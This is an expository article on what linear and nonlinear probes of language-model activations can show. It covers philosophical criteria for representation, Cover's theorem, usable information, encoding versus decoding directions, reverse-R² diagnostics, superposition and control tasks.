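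Ritchie and colleagues reject the fourth step. Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain couldn't use. Ritchie and colleagues think linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", because they will use any difference between the patterns, whether or not the brain does. They mention an old finding from psychology that linear models of decisions can predict surprisingly well even with more or less arbitrary weights.

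Their main evidence comes from the visual cortex, where neuroscientists know a good deal about what the cells do. In the primary visual cortex, V1, cells that respond most to the same tilt lie together in columns. A voxel is usually larger than a column, so it combines signals from cells that respond most to different tilts, yet classifiers can still decode the tilt of a striped pattern from a scan. This may be because the voxels sample the columns slightly unevenly, because the layout of the visual field on the cortex introduces a bias, or because the classifier relies on responses to the edges of the pattern. So even where the brain represents what the classifier decodes, the classifier may be using something else.

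Ritchie and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that no working scientist believes the dictum. They reply with quotations from prominent papers and reviews, one of which defines a property as "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neural activities can read it out.

Restricting the dictum to the regions where decoding works best, as another objection proposes, would point to the wrong region for visual motion. Seymour and colleagues classified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 but only 65 per cent from V5, an area that specialises in motion. The restriction would also suggest that poor decoding is evidence that information is absent, yet in macaques a classifier working from scans couldn't identify individual faces in areas where single-neuron recordings showed that the information was strongly present.

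The most serious objection is that decoding is enough to establish representation if it also predicts behaviour. In a 2007 experiment, people had to tell shapes apart while in a scanner. Two brain areas contained decodable information about the shapes, but decoding matched behaviour in only one, the lateral occipital cortex, where it succeeded when people answered correctly and failed when they answered wrongly. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence that behaviour depends on the information in that area. They argue that it isn't enough, because the information in an area can correlate reliably with the information the brain uses without being the same information. For example, activity in V1 predicts whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, but V1 mainly encodes simple features such as brightness and tilt. It may influence the later processing that determines the person's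 answer without representing what that processing represents.

Ritchie and colleagues prefer to connect the geometry of brain activity to a psychological model of how people decide. In two studies, people categorised objects faster when their brain's response lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of decisions predicts. The researchers think this makes it implausible that the information is in the wrong format. But their own reply to the third objection still seems to apply. A by-product that varied in step with the signal the brain uses would predict reaction times just as well.

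The argument about voxels doesn't apply to language models, because researchers can copy their activations exactly. The fourth step is also more plausible for a network, because the next layer computes weighted sums of the same numbers that the probe receives. But the probe's weights are fitted after the network's are fixed, so the two can compute different sums, as in the earlier two-number example.

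### Harding's tests

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a language model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform the task, and an activation must be able to misrepresent the property. She takes these from widely shared ideas in philosophy and turns each into a test that involves probes.

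The test for whether an activation carries information about a property is whether some probe can predict the property on sentences it was not trained on. The probe's average penalty on those sentences is an upper limit on the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activation is known, so a low penalty guarantees a minimum amount of information.

To test whether the model uses information about number, a researcher edits the activation to reduce that information, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the model's output gets worse. Nobody knows how the later layers decode number, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An edit counts as reducing the information only if every successful and plausible probe for number predicts it with less confidence. Probes for other properties must make nearly the same predictions as before. "Plausible" might mean that the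 probe is linear and no bigger than it needs to be. Nobody can check every such probe, so she suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

The last requirement guards against misreading an edit's effect. In the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us", the model should prefer "waves" to "wave". If an edit aimed at number leaves the model undecided, it may have removed the information that "man" is singular, or it may have disrupted the model's analysis of which noun is the subject. A probe for sentence structure could show whether the second had happened.

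The output must also get worse in the expected way. In an example Harding credits to an anonymous referee, a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent before the edit. If the edit moves both to 50 per cent, this supports the claim that the model was using the subject's number. If the model instead gives 99 per cent to "was" and 1 per cent to "were", its performance may be worse, but the edit has affected tense and not number.

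To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes a case the model gets wrong and edits the activation towards the truth. Harding imagines that BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, an edit that changes the probes' output from "verb" to "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. Similarly, if the model predicts "know" for the farmer near the clerks, and an edit towards "singular" makes it predict "knows", the state may have misrepresented the farmer. But the edit would have the same effect if the state merely caused the model to produce a plural verb. Harding's test therefore shows that the state contributed to the mistake, but further evidence is needed to establish whether it misrepresented the farmer.

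### How much can a probe test by itself?

Yetman offers four conditions that he thinks are jointly sufficient for a state to represent some feature. He doesn't claim that they are necessary.

| Condition | What it requires | How Yetman would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state carries information about the feature | Probing |
| Exploitability | The system can use that information | Probing |
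| Behaviour | Using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature | Interventions |
| Role | The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour | Interventions |

Behaviour is "robust" if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman requires this because representations are supposed to explain flexible behaviour. Someone with a map of Toronto can get between any two points in the city, while someone who has memorised one route is lost when the road is closed. For the same reason, Yetman objects to Harding making representation relative to a task. If a model represents grammatical number, this should help explain how it handles verbs, pronouns and anything else that depends on number.

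The second row of the table overstates what probing can show. Yetman argues that a large nonlinear network could learn any function that a small linear probe can learn. But this doesn't show that this particular network, with its weights already fixed, can use the information. Earlier in the article, Yetman says that testing exploitability will probably involve altering the state and watching the behaviour, which is an intervention. This fits his definition better, and it agrees with Ritchie and colleagues, who say that decoding can't show that information is even usable. On that reading, probing by itself addresses only the first condition.

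Yetman also drops Harding's criterion of misrepresentation. He argues that accurate representations don't always explain success, and that inaccurate ones don't always explain failure. A driver who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and one whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them. These are good reasons not to equate misrepresentation with poor performance. But Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible. This requirement is useful because, without it, a researcher who finds a state that wrongly marks the farmer as plural can always say that it correctly marks something else.

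### From "plural" to "the subject is plural"

A state may represent something without expressing a claim. Chalmers distinguishes concepts, such as *cat*, from propositions, such as *the cat sat on the mat*, which can be true or false. He points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans".

The same gap exists in the grammatical example. In "The farmer near the clerks", one noun is singular and the other is plural, so a model may well have both concepts active at once. To represent the subject as plural, it must attach *plural* to the subject. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on this problem for simple facts about people. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third detects which name goes with which country. Together they can produce a proposition such as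 "Greg lives in Italy". A similar method could test whether a model has attached *plural* to the clerks or to the farmer.

Chalmers then distinguishes propositions from the attitudes a system takes toward them. A system that represents "I win this game of chess" may hold this as a goal or as a prediction, and it will act differently in each case. Similarly, the state that a number probe detects might be a description of the subject or an instruction about the verb. Chalmers also distinguishes judgements that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. An ordinary probe receives only activations, so at best it detects active judgements.

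His long-term aim is a system that logs all of an AI system's important attitudes over time. Standard probes are poorly suited to this, because researchers must choose a proposition and collect labels before training a probe for it. The number probe has the same limitation, because it is trained on examples labeled "plural" and cannot supply a better description.

### One direction, three contents

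Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on sentences whose subject is "the farmer" or "the farmers". In these sentences, the plural subjects are exactly the ones that end in *s* and take "are". Labelling the sentences by any of these three properties gives the same labels, so the training problem and the best weights w are also the same. Even 100 per cent accuracy on such sentences would not be evidence for one description over the others. Sentences with other subjects, where the labels can differ, are needed to tell the descriptions apart.

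| Subject | Plural subject? | Ends in *s*? | Takes "are"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the farmers | yes | yes | yes |
| the children | yes | no | yes |
| the boss | no | yes | no |
| you (one person) | no | no | yes |

If the score is high for "the farmers" and "the children" but low for the other two, it follows plural subjects. If it is also high for "you", it follows the verb. Information alone can therefore rule out some contents, if the test includes the right sentences.

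Correlation is less helpful when the pattern isn't clean. Suppose the probe's score is high for "the farmers" and "the children", low for "you", and high for "the boss" in one sentence out of five. The state may represent plural subjects and sometimes misrepresent "the boss". Or it may represent something messier, such as "plural, or ending in *s* in certain contexts", in which case it is never wrong. The correlations are the same under both descriptions, so we can choose between them only by assuming something about the state's role.

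Some teleosemantic theories emphasise how the system produces the state, and others emphasise what later processes do with it. If production matters, the researcher should find out what the state responds to. "Sheep" is a useful test noun because it is spelled the same in the singular and the plural, so its spelling can't explain a change in the state between "this sheep" and "these sheep". If the state appeared during training at the same time as the model's verb agreement improved, and versions of the model that never developed the state made more agreement errors, that would also be evidence that the state is there to help with agreement.

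If use matters, we need to know which later computations depend on the state. Pronouns can again help distinguish a state that describes the subject from one that only determines the verb's form. "You are proud of yourself" and "You are proud of yourselves" have the same verb, but the first addresses one person and the second addresses several. If a model represents the subject's number separately from the verb, some state should differ between the two sentences and influence the last word. A state that marks only a final *s* on the subject might still help predict verbs, but altering it should make little difference when the subject is "the children", which is plural without an *s*.

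The researcher's choice of task also matters. If the task is to choose between "is" and "are", then "plural subject" and "takes 'are'" explain the model's success about equally well. The researcher can distinguish them only by looking at a wider range of behaviour, which supports Yetman's preference for generality. Even then, it may be impossible to edit one property without changing the other. Harding accepts that in some such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the state represents.

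### Can the assumption be tested without circularity?

Harding's tests use probes to decide whether an edit has changed grammatical number and nothing else, so the claim that a model represents number can be defended circularly. If an edit has no effect on the verb, a defender can say that the later layers decode number in a way that the probes missed. If the edit changes the tense instead, the defender can say that it accidentally disturbed another property, an interpretation Harding herself recommends. Either reply may be correct, but someone who always accepts one of them will never give up the claim.

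Activation patching raises a similar problem. To change the number a model represents from singular to plural, a researcher might copy an activation from a sentence about "the farmers" into the model while it processes an otherwise identical sentence about "the farmer". As Harding points out, this works only if the copied activation correctly represents "the farmers" as plural, so the researcher has to assume that the model represents number in order to interpret the test of whether it does.

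A researcher can address this circularity with evidence that doesn't depend on either the probe or a theory of representation, such as the probability that a model gives to "themselves". The researcher could train the probe and design the edit using only sentences about farmers and their verbs, and then state in advance what should happen to reflexive pronouns, where the rival contents lead to different predictions. If the edit changes the verbs and leaves the pronouns alone, the result favors "takes 'are'" over "plural subject". The researcher still has to assume that the edit isn't just damaging the activation, but can test this separately by comparing it with random edits of the same size, as Harding suggests. The experiment is then no more circular than others that depend on an instrument.

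Such an experiment can compare contents, but it can't show that having the right information and the right use makes a state a representation. That claim is part of the philosophical account, and no result about BERT would refute it. This hardly matters for predicting a model's verbs, because knowing the state's causes and effects is enough. It matters more when the model is wrong, as when it predicts "know" instead of "knows" for the farmer near the clerks. Turning the state off should correct the verb whether the state misrepresented the farmer or correctly marked the nearest noun. Evidence about how training produced the state could favour one of these descriptions, but only if we already accept that a state's history helps determine what it represents.

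## What the mathematics of linear decoding implies

Some limits on what a linear probe can show follow from the arithmetic of weighted sums, so they hold whichever account of representation is right. They apply to any system that produces lists of numbers, so a limit derived for brain recordings or image classifiers also applies to language models.

### How many labellings a line can fit

Three points in a plane that don't all lie on one line can be labelled "singular" or "plural" in eight ways, and for each of these some straight line has all the singulars on one side and all the plurals on the other. With four points, a straight line can separate the labels in at most 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

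In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published the count for any number of points. A linear probe with a constant b, working on N points in d dimensions, can perfectly fit

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

labellings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. For six points in a plane the formula gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32, exactly half of the 64 labellings. The pattern is the same in any number of dimensions: a probe can fit every labelling if N is at most d + 1, and half of them if N = 2(d + 1).

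With BERT's 768 numbers per token, a linear probe can therefore fit any labels on 769 activations, even labels decided by coin tosses. It can fit half of all possible labellings of 1,538 activations, but fewer than one in a trillion trillion of those for 2,000 activations. The theorem counts only perfect fits, however, and a probe that is allowed some mistakes can still do much better than chance on the 2,000 coin tosses it was trained on.

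So even for a linear probe, a perfect training score on a few hundred sentences is not evidence that the activations are related to the labels. If coin flips decided the labels, nothing the probe learned would help it predict the labels of held-out sentences, and it would get about half of them right. A score of 95 per cent on 1,000 held-out sentences therefore shows that the activations are related to the labels.

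Testing on held-out sentences can't show that a probe relies on a regularity shared by the training and test sentences. For example, a probe that follows the nearest noun will also do so in new sentences from the same source. Repeated words cause a subtler problem. Suppose a dataset contains only 700 different subject nouns, and the probe uses BERT's initial vector for each noun, without position information. The probe has only 700 distinct points to fit, however many sentences there are. By Cover's theorem, it can fit any labelling of the nouns, including a random one that makes "farmer" plural and "clerks" singular, and it will score 100 per cent on held-out sentences that reuse the same nouns. Control tasks, which the next section describes, measure this ability.

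### A layer can't add information

BERT computes every activation h from the sentence S and from nothing else. A basic result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then guarantees that for any property T

I(T; h) ≤ I(T; S)

No layer can hold more information about the subject's grammatical number than the sentence does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a layer often holds exactly as much. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the activations, so no information is lost, whatever the network has learned. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption of distinct activations mild, because there are infinitely more possible lists of real numbers than sentences, and an exact coincidence is vanishingly unlikely. They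 set aside the limited precision of real computers.

Finding that a layer contains information about number is therefore hardly a discovery. Layers differ in how easily a given kind of probe can extract that information, a point Alain and Bengio also made with their example of a lion image written in hexadecimal code.

Pimentel and colleagues drew a conclusion that few users of linear probes would welcome. As in Harding's test, a probe's average penalty on held-out data guarantees a minimum of information:

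I(T; h) ≥ H(T) − average penalty

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (Pimentel et al., 2020) uses a probe's performance to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic property. A better probe brings this bound closer to the true value, so the paper recommends always using the best-performing probe available, however complex. It also argues that, in terms of information, a probe that learns the task itself is no different from one that reveals what the representation encodes.

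Their experiment shows how hard this advice is to follow. They trained probes with several layers to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from either BERT's activations or word vectors from a system called fastText. For each estimate they trained 50 probes and kept the best. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. In Basque, the initial uncertainty of 3.17 bits fell to 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. Under their assumption, fastText can't be more informative than BERT, because BERT's activation identifies the word and so contains everything that fastText's vector could provide. They attributed the anomaly to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data, which means that even the best of 50 complex probes was partly measuring how easy the information was to extract.

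Pimentel and colleagues conceded that ease of extraction might be what users of simple probes had in mind all along, and called for a rigorous definition of it. Two months earlier, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had offered one, which Pimentel and colleagues mention in a footnote as a possible exception to the lack of such attempts. The definition starts from a family V of allowed predictors:

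I_V(h → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | h)

H_V(T | h) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the set V can achieve when predicting T from the activation h, and H_V(T) is the lowest achievable without h. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(T) − H_V(T | h) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, the difference is what a linear probe would measure with unlimited data.

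Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain all the information about the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Decrypting the messages creates usable information without adding any information in the ordinary sense.

A network can make a property linearly decodable by adding a single unit. Suppose an input consists of two independent fair coin tosses, a and b, each 0 or 1, and the property T is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The four inputs are the corners of a square and opposite corners share a label, so no line can separate the labels. The best linear predictor gives every input a probability of one half, and the usable information is zero bits. Now add a unit that outputs the product ab, which is 1 only if both tosses are 1. The weighted sum a + b − 2ab equals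 T exactly, so the usable information is now one bit. The ordinary mutual information between the input and T is one bit in both cases. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets and compares learning from embeddings with learning from raw word sequences, describes such features as making existing information more usable without creating any.

This makes simple probes a reasonable way to measure usable information, though not the total information a layer contains. It also suggests reporting the gain in usable information between the input and the layer, such as the increase Lasri and colleagues measured at BERT's blanked-out verb. However, the theory leaves the choice of V to the researcher. The natural choice would be whatever the rest of the network can compute, but the rest of the network has nonlinear layers, so it may be able to use information that a linear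 probe misses.

### Decoding weights and encoding directions

A trained probe comes with a list of weights, and it is tempting to treat them as a map of where the network keeps the property. Stefan Haufe and colleagues, writing about brain recordings in 2014, explained why this is a mistake. Suppose an activation has two numbers:

h₁ = z + n
h₂ = n

Here z is the property and n is something unrelated, such as the length of the sentence. By itself, h₂ carries no information about z. But the best linear decoder gives h₁ and h₂ equal and opposite weights, because subtracting h₂ from h₁ cancels n and leaves z. If z has a variance of 1 and n a variance of 4, a probe on h₁ alone explains 20 per cent of the variance in z, while a probe with w = (1, −1) explains all of it.

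The direction in which the activation encodes z is different. If z rises by one and n stays the same, h₁ rises by one and h₂ doesn't move, so the encoding direction is a = (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues gave a formula for getting from the weights to this direction:

a = Cov(h) w / Var(w·h)

Cov(h) is the matrix of variances and covariances of the activation's components. In the example, its rows are (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Since w·h equals z, the variance in the denominator is 1.

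A decoder can also give zero weight to a component that carries information about the property. If h₁ = z and h₂ = z + n, the best decoder is (1, 0), and someone judging by the weights would wrongly conclude that h₂ has nothing to do with the property.

This matters most when researchers use a probe's weights to change what a network does. Suppose someone adds w = (1, −1) to the first activation, hoping to raise z. The result is (z + n + 1, n − 1), the activation the network would have produced if z had been higher by 2 and n lower by 1. If the output changes, the cause may be the change in n, the sentence length. Adding (1, 0) would have raised z by 1 without changing n.

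The formula only partly solves the problem, because it describes how the activation varies with the probe's output. If plural subjects tend to occur in longer sentences in the training data, the vector a will also include some of the direction for length. No rearrangement of the probe's weights can separate this correlation in the data from the network's encoding of number.

### Random features and the October 2026 diagnostics

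A linear probe can also succeed because a layer offers so many different nonlinear functions of the input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost anything. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use a classical theorem to make this precise. Suppose a layer computes d random functions of the input, and a researcher wants to read k quantities from it with a total squared error of at most ε. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, a suitable linear probe exists if

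d ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ)

K limits the size of each random function, and R measures how complicated the quantities are relative to those functions. The layer does not need to be trained, but the quantities must be smooth enough for R to be finite. The theorem does not guarantee that 768 functions are enough. If the layer is wide enough, though, one should expect a probe to succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the quantities.

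Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with what they call a linear world model, in which the activation is mostly a linear image of the factors that generated the input:

h = Wz + μ + e

The list z contains the factors, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1. W is a fixed matrix of weights, μ is the average activation, and e is the remainder, which must be uncorrelated with z. The network is a linear world model with residual level σ² if the variance of e is at most σ² times the variance that the factors contribute. When σ² is small, the factors account for most of the activation's variance. A linear probe can succeed under a much weaker condition, because the factors only have to be linearly recoverable from the activation.

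To tell the two cases apart, they run the regression backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the activation, and its R² is the share of the factors' variance that it explains. The reverse R² is the share of the activation's variance that a linear function of the factors explains. Suppose an activation has 100 numbers, all with variance 1. Two of them are the factors, and the other 98 are uncorrelated with those factors. A probe recovers the factors perfectly, so the forward R² is 1. The reverse R² is

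2 / (2 + 98) = 0.02

If the other 98 numbers each had a variance of only 0.01, the forward R² would still be 1, but the reverse R² would be 2 / 2.98, or 0.67.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this on a small simulated network. They drew pairs of numbers from a square, turned each pair into 256 random waves, and fed the waves to a two-layer network. With random weights, the forward R² was close to 1 once the layers were about 100 units wide, while the reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. They then trained the same kind of network to report the original pair. At a width of 1,024, the forward R² was 1.000 with or without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The reverse R² was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it, so the two networks differed considerably in structure even though a probe scored the same on both. The penalty probably raised the reverse R² because reading a factor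 from a direction in which the activation hardly varies takes large weights, so penalising them pushes the factors into the directions in which it varies most.

The tests on real image models used cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, whose positions give twelve factors. The results in the first three rows are for the medium-sized version of DINOv3, an image model from Meta trained without labels.

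| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Same network, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its maximum | 0.31 | 0.04 |

The last row is needed because twelve factors can fill at most twelve dimensions of the activation, so the reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance in the twelve directions where the activation varies most. The random network's forward score also depends on how the probe is trained. When Kutluozen and colleagues used a fixed penalty on the probe's weights instead of choosing the best one, the score dropped from 0.66 to 0.33. Random activations vary less, so a probe needs bigger weights to read them, and the penalty discourages bigger weights. A researcher who uses a fixed penalty to compare a trained network with a random one could therefore halve the baseline by accident.

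All six transformers tested on these scenes had a higher reverse R² than their random versions, as did the two tested on photographs of celebrities. These results place trained models between a random feature map and a linear world model. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26). This is presumably because the largest model represents more than the twelve positions.

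The same study also trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on another. For the middle-sized DINOv3, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 (averaged over image patches). With random weights, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Transfer across styles is good evidence that a probe doesn't depend on details of one style, but it doesn't always distinguish trained from random networks. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the correlation across styles was 0.34 after training and 0.31 before.

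In an appendix, Kutluozen and colleagues ran the same diagnostics on the cartoon scenes themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The forward R² was 0.995, higher than for any network. The reverse R² was 0.42 of its maximum. The middle-sized DINOv3 reached 0.31 or 0.47 of the maximum, depending on how they read out its activations. So trained networks represent the positions much better than random ones do, but on these scenes not clearly better than the pixels do. Researchers should therefore use the raw input as a baseline as well as a random network.

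Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a low reverse R² rules out only a linear world model of the chosen factors, and that a high one doesn't establish such a model. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, DINOv3 with random weights had a reverse R² of 0.61 and trained DINOv3 only 0.09, even though the factors could be decoded far better from the trained network. The random network's activations varied along very few directions, and simple properties of the picture accounted for most of that variation. On another dataset, changing how the factors were written as numbers reversed the comparison. The reverse R² also undervalues factors that the network encodes along a curve or in directions with little variance.

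The last of these limits is serious for language. A sentence has thousands of properties, and whether its subject is singular or plural is only one of them. The reverse R² for that property would be tiny even in a network that relied on it for every verb. Variance also doesn't measure use, since a later layer can multiply a weak signal by a large weight. The paper does not apply the diagnostics to language models. A low score there for grammatical number would not be a concern, but a low score for a set of factors that supposedly makes up the model's whole representation of a board game would be more interesting.

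### What a failed probe means

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the phrase. They distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all features this way, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a single successful example makes it true however many other features fail. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the test data.

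Even for a single feature, a probe's success doesn't establish how the network represents it. If a network represents the days of the week as seven points evenly spaced around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six. A linear probe with one set of weights per day would therefore score perfectly, and a researcher might report seven separate directions when the representation is a circle in two dimensions.

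A failed probe can be just as misleading as a successful one. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which looks like evidence of a nonlinear representation. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent, so the board was linearly decodable in those terms. The probes for colour did worse because a piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, just as T depended on both coin tosses in the earlier example.

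A more basic problem is that a simple sum of directions can't attach *plural* to the right noun. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the hypothesis as a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, and note that the sum for the sequence 2, 1, 7 is the same as for 2, 7, 1. Likewise, a sum could not record whether the farmer or the clerks were plural, so no probe of any kind could recover it. Adding a separate concept for every combination of word and position would solve this, but would take an enormous number of concepts. Zhang and McCoy propose that networks instead multiply a vector for each item by a vector for its role and add up the products. A linear probe can still recover the item in a given role, and probes they built directly from this formula did about as well as trained ones. The success of linear probes therefore doesn't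 favour a plain sum of concepts over this account.

A linear probe can fail to detect even a feature that has its own direction if the network represents more features in a layer than the layer has numbers, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer with two numbers encodes three features, of which only one is active at a time: A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (½, ½). The encoding is linear, but C lies halfway between A and B, so no straight line has C on one side and both A and B on the other. Any line that separates C from A has B on the same side as C, so a probe trained only on examples of A and C could score 100 per cent and would then classify every B as C.

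Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that researchers routinely confuse linear encoding with linear recovery. They calculate that, with a million possible concepts and 100 active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active ones and a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions. These figures are rough because the formulas behind them give only rates of growth, and they concern recovering whichever concepts are active. A probe for one concept on a narrow dataset has an easier task, which may be why so many linear probes succeed. But a probe used this way is also most likely to fail on new combinations of concepts.

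The nonlinear methods also have problems. Sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for separating superposed features, failed on new combinations too in simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. A slower method succeeded almost perfectly when it was given the true directions, but nobody knows these for a real language model.

If a linear probe fails, a researcher may want to try a more flexible one, but a powerful enough probe will find anything that the input contains. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) offer a principle for deciding how much flexibility to allow. If two language models give identical outputs, a family of probes should not find a property in one model and miss it in the other. Both models compute their outputs as weighted sums of their final activations, and Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard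 conditions, one model's final activations must then be a linear transformation of the other's, possibly with a constant shift. A rule such as "use at most ten of the 768 numbers" violates the principle, because information held in ten numbers in one model may be spread over all 768 in the other.

They also require the family to be simple, meaning that a fixed, finite number of weights determines each probe. The only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some chosen degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case. Degree two adds products of pairs of activations, which is enough to solve both earlier examples. In the coin-toss example, T = a + b − 2ab, and in the example with A, B and C, the product of the two numbers is ¼ for C and zero for A and B.

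Cover's theorem implies that a more flexible probe can fit arbitrary labels on more activations. A full second-degree probe on 768 numbers has 296,065 weights including the constant, and it can fit any labels on that many activations in general position. Lee and Kondor therefore use a version with far fewer weights, which multiplies two weighted sums. On a task about agreement between words, in several sizes of the Pythia model, it beat linear probes by 17 to 20 percentage points on a measure of how often the probe scores a positive example above a negative one. A researcher who tried only a linear probe on that task would have badly underestimated how well the labels can be decoded from the activations.

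The principle doesn't determine which degree to choose, and Lee and Kondor prove the underlying symmetry only for the final layer. The symmetry may not hold in the middle of a network, where many layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, so a transformation that mixed the numbers together would change what the network computes. The individual numbers may matter in those layers, and nobody has yet worked out which family of probes would suit them.

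## Controlled tests: random labels, untrained networks and unneeded information

Researchers can rarely calculate from the mathematics of linear decoding how well a probe would do on a given dataset if the structure it is supposed to reveal were absent. Instead, they remove the structure and run the same probe again. They may replace the labels with random ones, replace the trained network with an untrained one, or train a network on data in which the property is of no use. Each comparison tests a claim about a successful probe, and which of the five claims it tests depends on what was removed.

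### Random labels for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used part-of-speech tagging as their main example. This task labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word vectors. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, with common tags more likely, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. For example, "farmer" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence.

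Knowing grammar doesn't help with such labels. The probe has to recover the word from its activation and recall the tag that the word happened to draw, and it can only guess at words that were missing from its training data. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent.

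| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones, so its extra flexibility mostly helped it memorise. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not fix this. On the harder task of finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, the large probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0 per cent) than with real ones (92.3).

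The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the annotators had marked it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe combined a clue for plurals with a clue for names, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the nonlinear probe's answers are weaker evidence about ELMo.

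Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but the probe may still have relied on a real regularity when there was one. We therefore can't conclude that 71.2 of the linear probe's 97.2 points came from memorising. A more direct baseline is to give each word its most frequent tag. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that this was right 89.9 per cent of the time on similar newspaper text. By that measure, only about seven points of the linear probe's score required more than knowing the word.

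A control task tests the first of the five claims, that the property is decodable, against one rival explanation, that the probe has memorised words. A probe for grammatical number that follows the noun nearest the verb hasn't memorised words, so it could be just as selective as one that follows the subject. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

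The random-label test also needs changing when a probe predicts grammatical number at a blanked-out verb. Every blank is the same placeholder, so drawing one label per distinct word would give every sentence the same label, and any probe would score 100 per cent. A researcher could instead draw a random label for each subject noun. The labels should be random with respect to the property but still learnable through whatever shortcut the probe might be using.

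*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether activation patching will succeed with a given hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning. Early states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well the probe can recover position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that only position can help predict them. All 50 probes beat the shuffled version. On average, their probability of scoring a successful state above a failed one was higher by 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

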